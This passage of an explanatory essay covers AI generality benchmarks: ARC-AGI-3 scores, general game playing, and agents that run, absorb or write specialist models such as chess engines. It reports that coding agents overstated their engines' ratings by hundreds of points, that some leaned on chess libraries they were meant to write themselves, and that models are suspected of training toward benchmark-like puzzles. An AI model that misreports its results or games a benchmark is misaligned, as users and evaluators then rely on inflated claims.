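The full measure averages this over many tasks and gives more weight to the valuable ones.

Suppose a person and a program reach the same level at a new card game with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The person needs a few hands, or 0.1 of experience, so their efficiency is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 3. The program needs thousands of hands, or 0.9 of experience, so its efficiency is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6, a fifth of the person's. If the program's developers had instead written 90% of the solution into it, leaving 10% to learn, its efficiency would still be 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.6.

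Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this definition relies on quantities that nobody can calculate exactly, so practical tests use substitutes. The tests contain problems that require little prior knowledge, and they measure experience in examples or moves.

### Changing the game for a trained specialist

Most specialized game programs can't start a different game. *Learning to Play* notes that AlphaZero can teach itself three games only if its network's input and output layers suit each one. Its chess network has 4,672 outputs, each for a type of chess move from a particular square, and none represents placing a stone on a Go board. Programmers can replace the layers, but AlphaZero then has to start training again from random weights.

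Researchers can also change a game slightly enough that the specialist can still play it. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues did this with Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Are Not Even Close to Human Intelligence* (2025). Their changes made the games simpler, yet the trained agents' scores often fell sharply, while people coped well. In Pong, for example, an agent can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the two usually move together. If the opponent stands still after hitting the ball, its paddle no longer indicates where the ball is.

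More varied training reduces this problem, but agents may need a great deal of variety. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on computer-generated levels of a simple platform game. Even agents trained on 16,000 levels did noticeably worse on new ones.

Language models can fail in a similar way when a familiar game changes. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested them on formal descriptions of games, including altered versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.950 on checkers but 0.000 on a version with a small board. Two scores aren't enough to establish the cause, but a smaller board should not be harder for a system that follows the rules it is given.

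*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) proposes a stricter test, in which the rules change during play without warning. This is harder because the agent must notice for itself that its actions no longer have the expected effects before it can start exploring again.

### General game playing competitions

Stanford researchers organized the first general game playing competition in 2005. The programs received each game's rules only at the start of a match, so developers could not prepare them for particular games. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) describes the aim as building agents that interpret a new game's rules while running and learn to play it competently.

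The organizers wrote the rules in the Game Description Language, a logical notation that specifies the starting position, the legal moves, the effect of each move and the conditions for winning. In noughts and crosses, for example, one rule lets a player mark an empty square on their turn. Each program could also use the rules to simulate what would follow from any move.

CadiaPlayer, a program from Reykjavik University, won the competition in 2007, 2008 and 2012 with Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulations and concentrates on the moves that do best. AlphaZero's search developed from this method. Unlike AlphaZero, CadiaPlayer had no trained network, so it evaluated a move by playing largely random games from that move to the end.

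Tree search needs no training, works for any game it can simulate quickly, and can still beat leading language models at simple games. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), three frontier models each played ten games of Connect Four against a player that moved at random and ten against a tree search. They won every game against the random player and none against the search, losing after an average of 10.3 of their own moves. With perfect play, each side makes at least 20 moves.

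The General Video Game AI competition extended the test to arcade games. According to *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (2020), most of the successful entries used tree search there too. The organizers later added a learning track, in which an agent had to learn an unfamiliar game quickly without a simulator, so it could find out what an action did only by trying it.

### From ARC puzzles to ARC-AGI-3

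Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles, alongside his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to reflect a shape or fill every enclosed area with one colour. Because every puzzle has its own rule, memorizing the answers to old puzzles does not help with new ones.

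The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Entrants reached 53.5% in 2024. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

Those gains may partly reflect practice on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that a developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with leading models, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly interpreted the number 3 as green, the standard ARC code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In Chollet's terms, that part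 of the gains would be skill acquired through more training data.

In March 2026, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it must experiment to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and use no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". They are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't matter.

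### How ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs to complete each level the first time it plays:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%. One that takes 100 would score 1%, but the official test stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions. Credit for beating the baseline is also capped.

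Later levels count for more because they combine everything the player has learned so far. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. One that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people on each scores 25%, so an agent can finish a game and still get a low score.

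Only actions in the game count toward the score. An agent can reason for hours or simulate thousands of moves without losing points, so the score measures how much experience the agent needs rather than how much computation it uses.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one. A typical person who tried them all might score well below 100%. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

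### Scores during 2026

The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. The next table gives official scores on the 55 hidden games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. The July score comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, and the May score from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

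| Reported | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The two harnesses differ in what a model can remember. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations to fit the context window. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the official leaderboard.

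For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Even on the lowest reasoning setting, it scored 96.7% with the adapter, compared with 35.2% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the highest setting with the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

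Astra learned from fewer moves than people did but cost roughly 20 times as much. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed.

Some of the improvement since March could come from training on similar games, as with the earlier puzzles. The hidden games are deliberately harder than the public ones and use different mechanics, which makes such training less effective. But developers have been able to train on imitations of the public games since March, and scores alone can't show how much they did.

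### Three ways to adapt

A model can adapt within its context window, the text and images it can take into account at one time. Its weights stay the same, but earlier moves and their results influence its next choice. This learning is immediate but disappears when the conversation ends. It also depends on how the model interprets its input. Gregory Kamradt, the ARC Prize Foundation's president, explains in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that early models sometimes mistook a new game for a familiar one.

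An agent can also write notes or code. With the standard harness, Astra invented a shorthand for objects, rules and plans, and carried it from move to move. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote new programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. It used a fourth program to check its predictions against what happened.

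Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, makes this approach systematic. The model writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against every move so far and corrects it when a prediction fails. It then plans inside the program, where it can try moves without making them in the real game. The agent has to build this simulator itself, whereas general game playing competitions supplied one. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99% on the public games.

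The third way is to change the model's weights. Many of the best ARC entries since 2024 have used test-time training, in which a program briefly trains its network on variations of a puzzle's examples before answering. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent that carries updated weights from one ARC-AGI-3 game to the next, with a score of 63.1% on the public games. Changes to the weights can last indefinitely and don't take up space in the context window, but they can cause the model to forget what it learned earlier and gradually lose the ability to learn.

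| Test | What the agent receives | Adaptation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| General game playing | Complete rules | Any kind, within the time limit |
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 contests | A few solved examples | Any kind, within the computing limit |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Screens and available actions | Context within a move, notes between moves |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | Screens and available actions | Context throughout the game |
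| ARC-AGI-3 contest | Screens and available actions | Any kind, within the computing limit |

The official ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore measure what a model can do with fixed weights. The model starts each game without anything it learned from the others, so the scores don't measure whether it would be better at its hundredth new game than at its first.

### When a purpose-built entry wins

The foundation also runs contests for systems built specifically for its games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* reports that StochasticGoose, by Tufa Labs, won a trial contest in 2025 with a score of 12.58%. It trained a small network during play to predict which actions would change the screen. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), agents in the trial could take up to 96,000 actions in a game, and the number of actions mattered only for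 breaking ties. The squared efficiency score now gives almost no credit for such extensive trial and error.

Tufa Labs also won the 2026 contest, with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, its entry for an earlier stage of that contest was a small open language model that played by writing and running Python. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, with 81.2% using the standard harness, but the contest used different hidden games and much stricter compute limits, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

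A purpose-built program that wins on the hidden games has adapted to them, since neither the program nor its designers had seen them before. But the designers knew that the games would be small, turn-based and played on a coloured grid, and they chose the program's tools and strategies accordingly. By Chollet's definition, that knowledge is part of the program's priors. A win shows that a system can specialize in learning one family of games. Researchers would have to run the program unchanged on a different kind of problem to find out whether its ability to learn extends further.

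The foundation tested how far such designs carry over between games within ARC-AGI-3. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games and then tried the harnesses on the others. In a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, which shows that the model could read the screen and play well once it had a suitable strategy. But the strategy did not suit every game. In another, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

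High scores on the public games are even weaker evidence. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on them from 30% to 100%. The foundation reached the same score with a program that only replays human solutions. NVIDIA's system may be far more general than that program, but its score can't prove this because its developers could study the games.

### Can AI learn a new video game?

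In 2026, Julian Togelius of New York University and several colleagues argued that AI still can't learn an unfamiliar video game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarizes their objections to the main methods. Reinforcement learning needs enormous amounts of play and produces agents that can fail when colours or positions change. Tree search needs a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern games don't provide. Language models have learned mainly from text, and their successes at well-known games often depend on software written for each game.

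Togelius tested language models on an updated version of the General Video Game AI benchmark. In NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, he summed up the results: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." *AI GameStore* (2026) also found poor performance when it tested seven models on 100 games based on popular titles from the App Store and the online game shop Steam. The best model scored less than 10% of the human average on most of the games.

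The evidence on reinforcement learning is more mixed, with learning times that vary widely by game and method. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* cites an agent driven by curiosity that needed four million actions, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually master even unfamiliar mechanics in under ten hours. The agent was slower than a person but still within "tens of hours". In 2021, EfficientZero needed only two hours per game to reach a median score slightly above a human tester's on 26 Atari games, though its developers knew in advance which games it would face. DreamerV3's agents needed up to 58 days of game time to find a diamond in Minecraft.

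The argument about language models has held up less well. Togelius and his colleagues wrote that when a language model faces a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure." That was accurate for ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%, but by September GPT-6 Astra had completed nearly all of the hidden games. Togelius and his colleagues also described programming as one "game" that AI has mastered, because its rules are clear and its feedback is immediate. Programming has proved useful for other games, since an agent can write a program that simulates a new game and then use it to plan.

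ARC-AGI-3 is still much easier than the test Togelius and his colleagues propose, in which an agent must win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store after only as much practice as a person would need. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic and turn-based and take people about 20 minutes at most, whereas many commercial games run in real time, involve chance and last dozens of hours. GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed, but that game is decades old and has many guides online. Google DeepMind (2026), which develops general game-playing agents called SIMA, still wrote that such agents "could" adapt to new game content in real time.

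Length alone can make a game a different problem for an agent. At the curiosity-driven agent's rate of 30 actions per second, 20 minutes of play is 36,000 actions and 37 hours is about four million. No current model could keep four million screens in its context window, so an agent in a long game would have to rely on its notes, its code or changes to its weights. The official ARC-AGI-3 scores give little evidence of how well a model can do that over dozens of hours.

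## General agents that use, absorb or build specialists

A general agent that can't match a specialist on its own may not need to, because it can use the specialist or build one. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2025), applies this argument to people. A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea. Humans evolved to do neither, but they fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales in machines they designed.

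The essay concedes that people can't play superhuman chess unaided, at least within the time limits of a game. But people wrote Stockfish, so by the standard used for the falcon and the whale, humanity is superhuman at chess too.

How much credit a general agent deserves for a result depends on what it contributed. An agent that writes a new chess engine deserves much more credit for the quality of its play than one that installs Stockfish, an existing engine, and copies its moves.

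The falcon comparison also relies on the work of many people over centuries, most of whom specialized in something, such as engines or metals. It is good evidence that general intelligence can eventually produce specialists, but weaker evidence of what one agent can do on a fixed budget.

### Running a specialist that someone else built

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested how well agents can use published specialist models. They measured how much of the distance between a language model and a specialist the agent covers:

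share of gap closed = (agent's score − backbone's score) / (specialist's score − backbone's score)

The backbone is the agent's language model answering alone, without tools. If the backbone scores 40, the specialist 80 and the agent 70, the agent has closed (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75 of the gap. A share of 0 means the agent did no better than its backbone, and a share of 1 means it matched the specialist.

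Each agent had a computer with one graphics processor, the specialists' weights and software, and a short description of each specialist. There was no ready-made command for running them, so the agent had to write its own code. The study used four tasks:

- **Redshift.** The agent estimates how much the expansion of the universe has stretched the light from 20 galaxies. The specialist, AstroCLIP, needs carefully prepared images.
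- **Promoters.** The agent decides which of 613 DNA sequences are promoters, the regions where a cell starts reading a gene. It must first fine-tune the specialist, DNABERT-2.
- **RNA folding.** The agent predicts which parts of 300 RNA molecules pair up. The raw output of the specialist, RiNALMo, needs further processing to give valid structures.
- **Astronomy.** The agent answers 152 multiple-choice questions. The specialist, AstroSage-8B, is weaker than the backbone, so the agent should ignore it.

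Wiedmann and colleagues varied the information in the agent's instructions, its use of written reasoning, how strongly the prompt asked it to check its answer, the time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes) and the model size (three sizes of Qwen3.5). They ran each of the 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks, for a total of 8,640 runs. The next table gives average scores for the runs that finished in time. A perfect score is 1 on every task.

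| Task | Runs finished | Backbone alone | Specialist | Agent | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redshift | 76.3% | −2.701 | 0.753 | −0.109 | 0.750 |
| Promoters | 89.3% | −0.030 | 0.746 | 0.625 | 0.844 |
| RNA folding | 61.7% | 0.000 | 0.735 | 0.628 | 0.854 |
| Astronomy | 95.3% | 0.967 | 0.671 | 0.685 | Not defined |

The agents came fairly close to the specialists on promoters and RNA folding, but the redshift figure of 0.75 is misleading. Guessing the average redshift for every galaxy would score 0. The backbone alone scored so far below 0 that the agents closed three quarters of the gap to the specialist and still scored below 0. If the gap is measured from the average guess instead of the backbone, the agents' share falls to −0.14.

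On these three tasks, choosing a specialist was easier for the agents than running it correctly. They ran the right one in at least 94% of runs, although they had at most four to choose from. On the redshift task, every finished run with a full recipe in its instructions matched the specialist's score, but about 90% of finished runs given only the task description did no meaningfully better than the simple guess.

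Across the three tasks, the information given to the agent mattered more than the time limit or the size of the Qwen model. In Wiedmann and colleagues' separate tests of Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered most. Someone who can write a full recipe has already solved much of the problem, so the runs with less information are better evidence of what an agent contributes.

The astronomy task tested whether an agent would decline to use a specialist. The agents had general instructions that the models provided "may or may not be relevant", yet they used AstroSage in 99.8% of runs. The backbone alone would have answered about 147 of the 152 questions correctly, while the agents averaged about 104. Accuracy was lowest, at 61.7%, when the instructions explained exactly how to run AstroSage.

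Wiedmann and colleagues also gave some agents a tool that scored their current answers against the correct ones. On the three tasks other than astronomy, the tool raised the medium-sized Qwen model's share of the gap closed from 0.82 to 0.92. In astronomy, it raised accuracy only from 70.7% to 72.5%. An agent that has never tried answering the questions itself has little reason to think a score of about 70% is poor.

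Asking the agents to check their work had little effect, and in about three quarters of runs without the scoring tool, they checked only the format of the answer. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may have better judgment. But Claude Sonnet 5, with an accuracy of 67.9%, did no better in astronomy than the larger Qwen models.

### Queen, a language model with a chess network inside

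An agent that calls a specialist normally sees only its output. Bhaskar and colleagues built a closer combination called Queen, in which a language model reads a chess network's internal calculations. Queen chooses a move and explains it in ordinary language, which chess engines can't do. It has three parts:

1. The search-free network from Leela Chess Zero reads the position. Each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every square of the board.
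2. SmolLM3, a general language model with three billion weights and little or no chess training, writes the move and the explanation.
3. A bridge with about 470 million weights carries information from the first network to the second.

The bridge uses cross-attention. At each point in the text, it calculates a weight for every square, averages the information about the squares according to these weights, and adds the result to the language model's own calculations. If the next word should name the piece on e4, a well-trained bridge will give most of the weight to e4. The bridge repeats this process at 16 depths in the language model, so the model can draw on both early and late stages of the chess network's analysis.

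Training began with questions that a program could generate and check. Some were about which pieces stood on a given line or which captures were legal. Others were the same kinds of question about the position after a sequence of up to eight moves. This stage kept both networks frozen and trained only the bridge and some new symbols for pieces and squares. The combined model eventually answered 96% of the hardest type of question correctly.

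Next, Bhaskar and colleagues paid $652 for GPT-5.6 Sol to explain 15,000 positions. They discarded explanations that recommended illegal or poor moves and trained Queen on most of the remaining 8,602. From this stage on, training also changed the language model's weights. Queen now had a rating of 1782.

Seven rounds of further training followed, each with the same basic steps:

1. Queen analyses a position and names three promising moves.
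2. It analyses the position that follows each of those moves.
3. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the three analyses into an explanation of why one move is best.
4. Queen trains on the combined explanation, so that it learns to produce something similar from the original position alone.

Like AlphaZero, Queen learns to reproduce the results of a search without running it. But its training also uses a second specialist, Stockfish, which replaces the worst of Queen's three moves with a better one if all three are mistakes. The researchers also use Stockfish to reject a new explanation if its main line of play is worse than the old explanation's.

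Queen's ratings after each round were 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. Each rating comes from only 32 games. The formula applied earlier to Gemini 3.1 Pro gives the last rating a margin of about ±160 points, so the drop in the fifth round may be chance. The overall gain of 915 points is far too large to be chance.

The chess network alone is still stronger than Queen, which contains it. Novaknown gives the network's rating as 2987, so Queen's expected score against it is 0.16 per game. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the loss of strength to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words. But Queen doesn't just copy the network, since it chose a different move in 538 of 1,000 positions that had at least five nearly equal moves.

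Without the chess network, the language model was rated 514. Bhaskar and colleagues measured this before the seven rounds, so it should be compared with 1782 rather than 2697. The true difference may be larger, because 514 appears to be the rating their method gives a player that loses all 32 games. A version that kept the chess network but skipped the question-and-answer training was also rated 514, so the network didn't help the language model until the model had learned to interpret it.

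Bhaskar and colleagues also tried replacing Sol's explanations with text generated from the handwritten evaluation that Stockfish's developers had removed from their program. This version started at 2115, compared with 1782 for the version with Sol's explanations, and was still ahead after three rounds, at 2497 to 2346. So the project didn't need a leading general model as a teacher.

Queen was tested only on chess, so we don't know how much general ability it keeps. The first stage of training left SmolLM3's weights unchanged, so switching off the bridge at that point would have restored the original model. This no longer worked once the language model itself was trained on chess explanations, with well over 100,000 new examples in each round. Such training can cause a model to forget other skills, which could be measured by giving SmolLM3 and Queen the same tests in other subjects. It might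 be safer to keep the language model frozen throughout and train a separate bridge for each specialist, though that system might also play worse chess.

### Coding agents that write chess engines

Coding agents can write a working chess engine from scratch, but the ones they wrote in early 2026 were much weaker than Stockfish. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) studied 34 engines in 17 programming languages, including Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with only eight commands. Acher asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and improve the engines but gave them no chess knowledge or design.

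The agents built at least one working engine in every language. Acher and Jézéquel measured the engines' strength by playing them against five reference engines with known ratings. They also played many of the weaker engines against each other. The table compares some of the results with the agents' own estimates.

| Language | Agent's estimate | Measured rating |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 2212 | 2096 ± 132 |
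| Rust | 1879 | 1989 ± 105 |
| C++ | 2087 | 1709 ± 111 |
| Python | 1800 | 1616 ± 55 |
| x86-64 assembly | 2481 | 1403 ± 196 |
| SQL | 900–1020 | 523 ± 297 |

The Java engine was the strongest, at about the level of a very good club player. It is rated roughly 1,700 points below Stockfish's rating on the CCRL list for fast games. The two scales may not match exactly, but even a correction of several hundred points would leave the Java engine with almost no chance of beating Stockfish. The models behind these agents date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer agents may build stronger engines.

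The programming language mattered partly because slower programs examine fewer positions. When an agent translated the Java engine into Rust and COBOL without changing its design, the Rust version was rated 1922 and the COBOL version 1404.

The median cost of building an engine in a mainstream language was about $40 at a standard price for the agents' tokens, while COBOL and Brainfuck engines cost up to $480. A user could have an engine for about the price of three games played by GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and the engine could then play thousands more at almost no cost.

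The agents often overestimated how well their engines played. Of the 15 estimates that Acher and Jézéquel examined most closely, 11 were 200 to 1,100 points too high. The agents usually played only 10 to 30 games against each opponent, often with a fraction of a second per move. They also relied on weakened versions of Stockfish that played below their nominal ratings.

These errors affected the engines as well as the reports, because the agents used the estimates to decide which changes to keep and when to stop. Acher and Jézéquel gave one agent another attempt at an engine in C, with reliable opponents to test against. The engine's rating rose from 1415 to 1798 for about $30. This was a single trial, but it suggests the agent could have built a better engine by measuring its progress properly.

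Some agents also used existing chess libraries instead of writing the whole engine themselves. Codex was supposed to write one engine in CSS, a language for styling web pages, but its early drafts used a Python library for the rules and legal moves. One of its Rust engines also relied on a library for these.

Even the engines written from scratch depended on decades of published work. Alpha-beta search and most other parts of a chess engine are described in many articles and public programs, which were probably in the models' training data. Acher and Jézéquel found little copied code, but a familiar design makes the task much easier. An agent would deserve more credit if it wrote a strong program for a newly invented game, or if it trained its own evaluation network instead of writing the evaluation by hand.

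### Coordinating many specialists

A general coordinator could combine the strengths of many specialists with the ability to adapt. It could send chess positions to Stockfish and protein sequences to a structure predictor, and handle anything else itself. Developers could add a specialist without retraining the others, so the system would not lose old skills when it gained new ones. OpenAI similarly divided the work in its minibinder experiment between GPT-6.2 and specialist models.

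Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, object that a central coordinator is a bottleneck because all information has to pass through it. Its mistakes also affect every specialist, and each new agent gives it more to track. They replaced the coordinator with a market in which agents bid to take the next step. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward from the task.

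Suppose a search agent wins the first step with a bid of 2, and a calculating agent wins the second with a bid of 3 and earns a reward of 10. The search agent pays 2 and receives the calculating agent's 3, for a profit of 1. The calculating agent pays 3 and receives 10, for a profit of 7. An agent can therefore earn money by doing work that helps the agents after it. Agents that run out of money disappear, and the richest produce altered copies of themselves.

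In one experiment, agents in the market answered questions about company finances. Each specialist could use only one of four tools, such as a search of official filings or a web search. Qi and colleagues then added a generalist with all four tools to see whether it would take over. The generalists multiplied briefly after about 11 tasks but soon fell back to one, while the group that searched filings and the group that searched the web each grew to between five and eight agents.

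Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the agents' instructions changed. The filing agents' instructions became more exact on details such as matching the right company and financial year, while the generalist's filled up with broad advice about every part of the job. This is a small-scale example of Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from finite resources, where the resource is the length of the instructions.

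It provides little evidence about special-purpose systems, however, because every agent in the market used the same frozen language model, and the specialists differed from the generalist only in their instructions and tools. The number of copies also measures success in the auction rather than the quality of an agent's answers.

The market averaged 52.5% on the finance questions, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with every tool. But on a set of mathematics problems it averaged 43.9%, below the 51.9% of a single unrestricted agent, although its best run scored 57.0%.

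Cost and delay are problems for any coordinator built on a large language model. In tests by Wiedmann and colleagues, an average RNA run took eight minutes and cost 42 cents for 300 molecules. That is cheap for a one-off job, but someone who repeats it every day would do better to save the agent's code and run the specialist directly.

The language models in those tests typically took two to five seconds to produce each step, far too slow to control a robot that needs several commands per second. For such a robot, the general agent could choose and set up a specialist in advance but would have to let the specialist act alone.

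The coordinator must also judge when to trust a specialist. Suppose that on half of a user's tasks the specialist is right 95% of the time and the general model 70%, while on the other half the specialist is right 40% of the time and the general model 80%. The result depends on how often the coordinator picks the better of the two:

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always use the specialist | 67.5% |
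| Never use the specialist | 75.0% |
| Pick the better one 80% of the time | 81.0% |
| Always pick the better one | 87.5% |

In this example, a coordinator that picks the better option less than about 62% of the time is worse than having no specialist. The agents in the astronomy task almost always used the specialist, which is the worst policy in the table.

A short trial could prevent many of these mistakes. On 20 astronomy questions with known answers, the backbone would get about 19 right and AstroSage about 13, a gap usually large enough to show which is better. But a trial needs problems with known answers, and there may not be any for a truly new kind of task.
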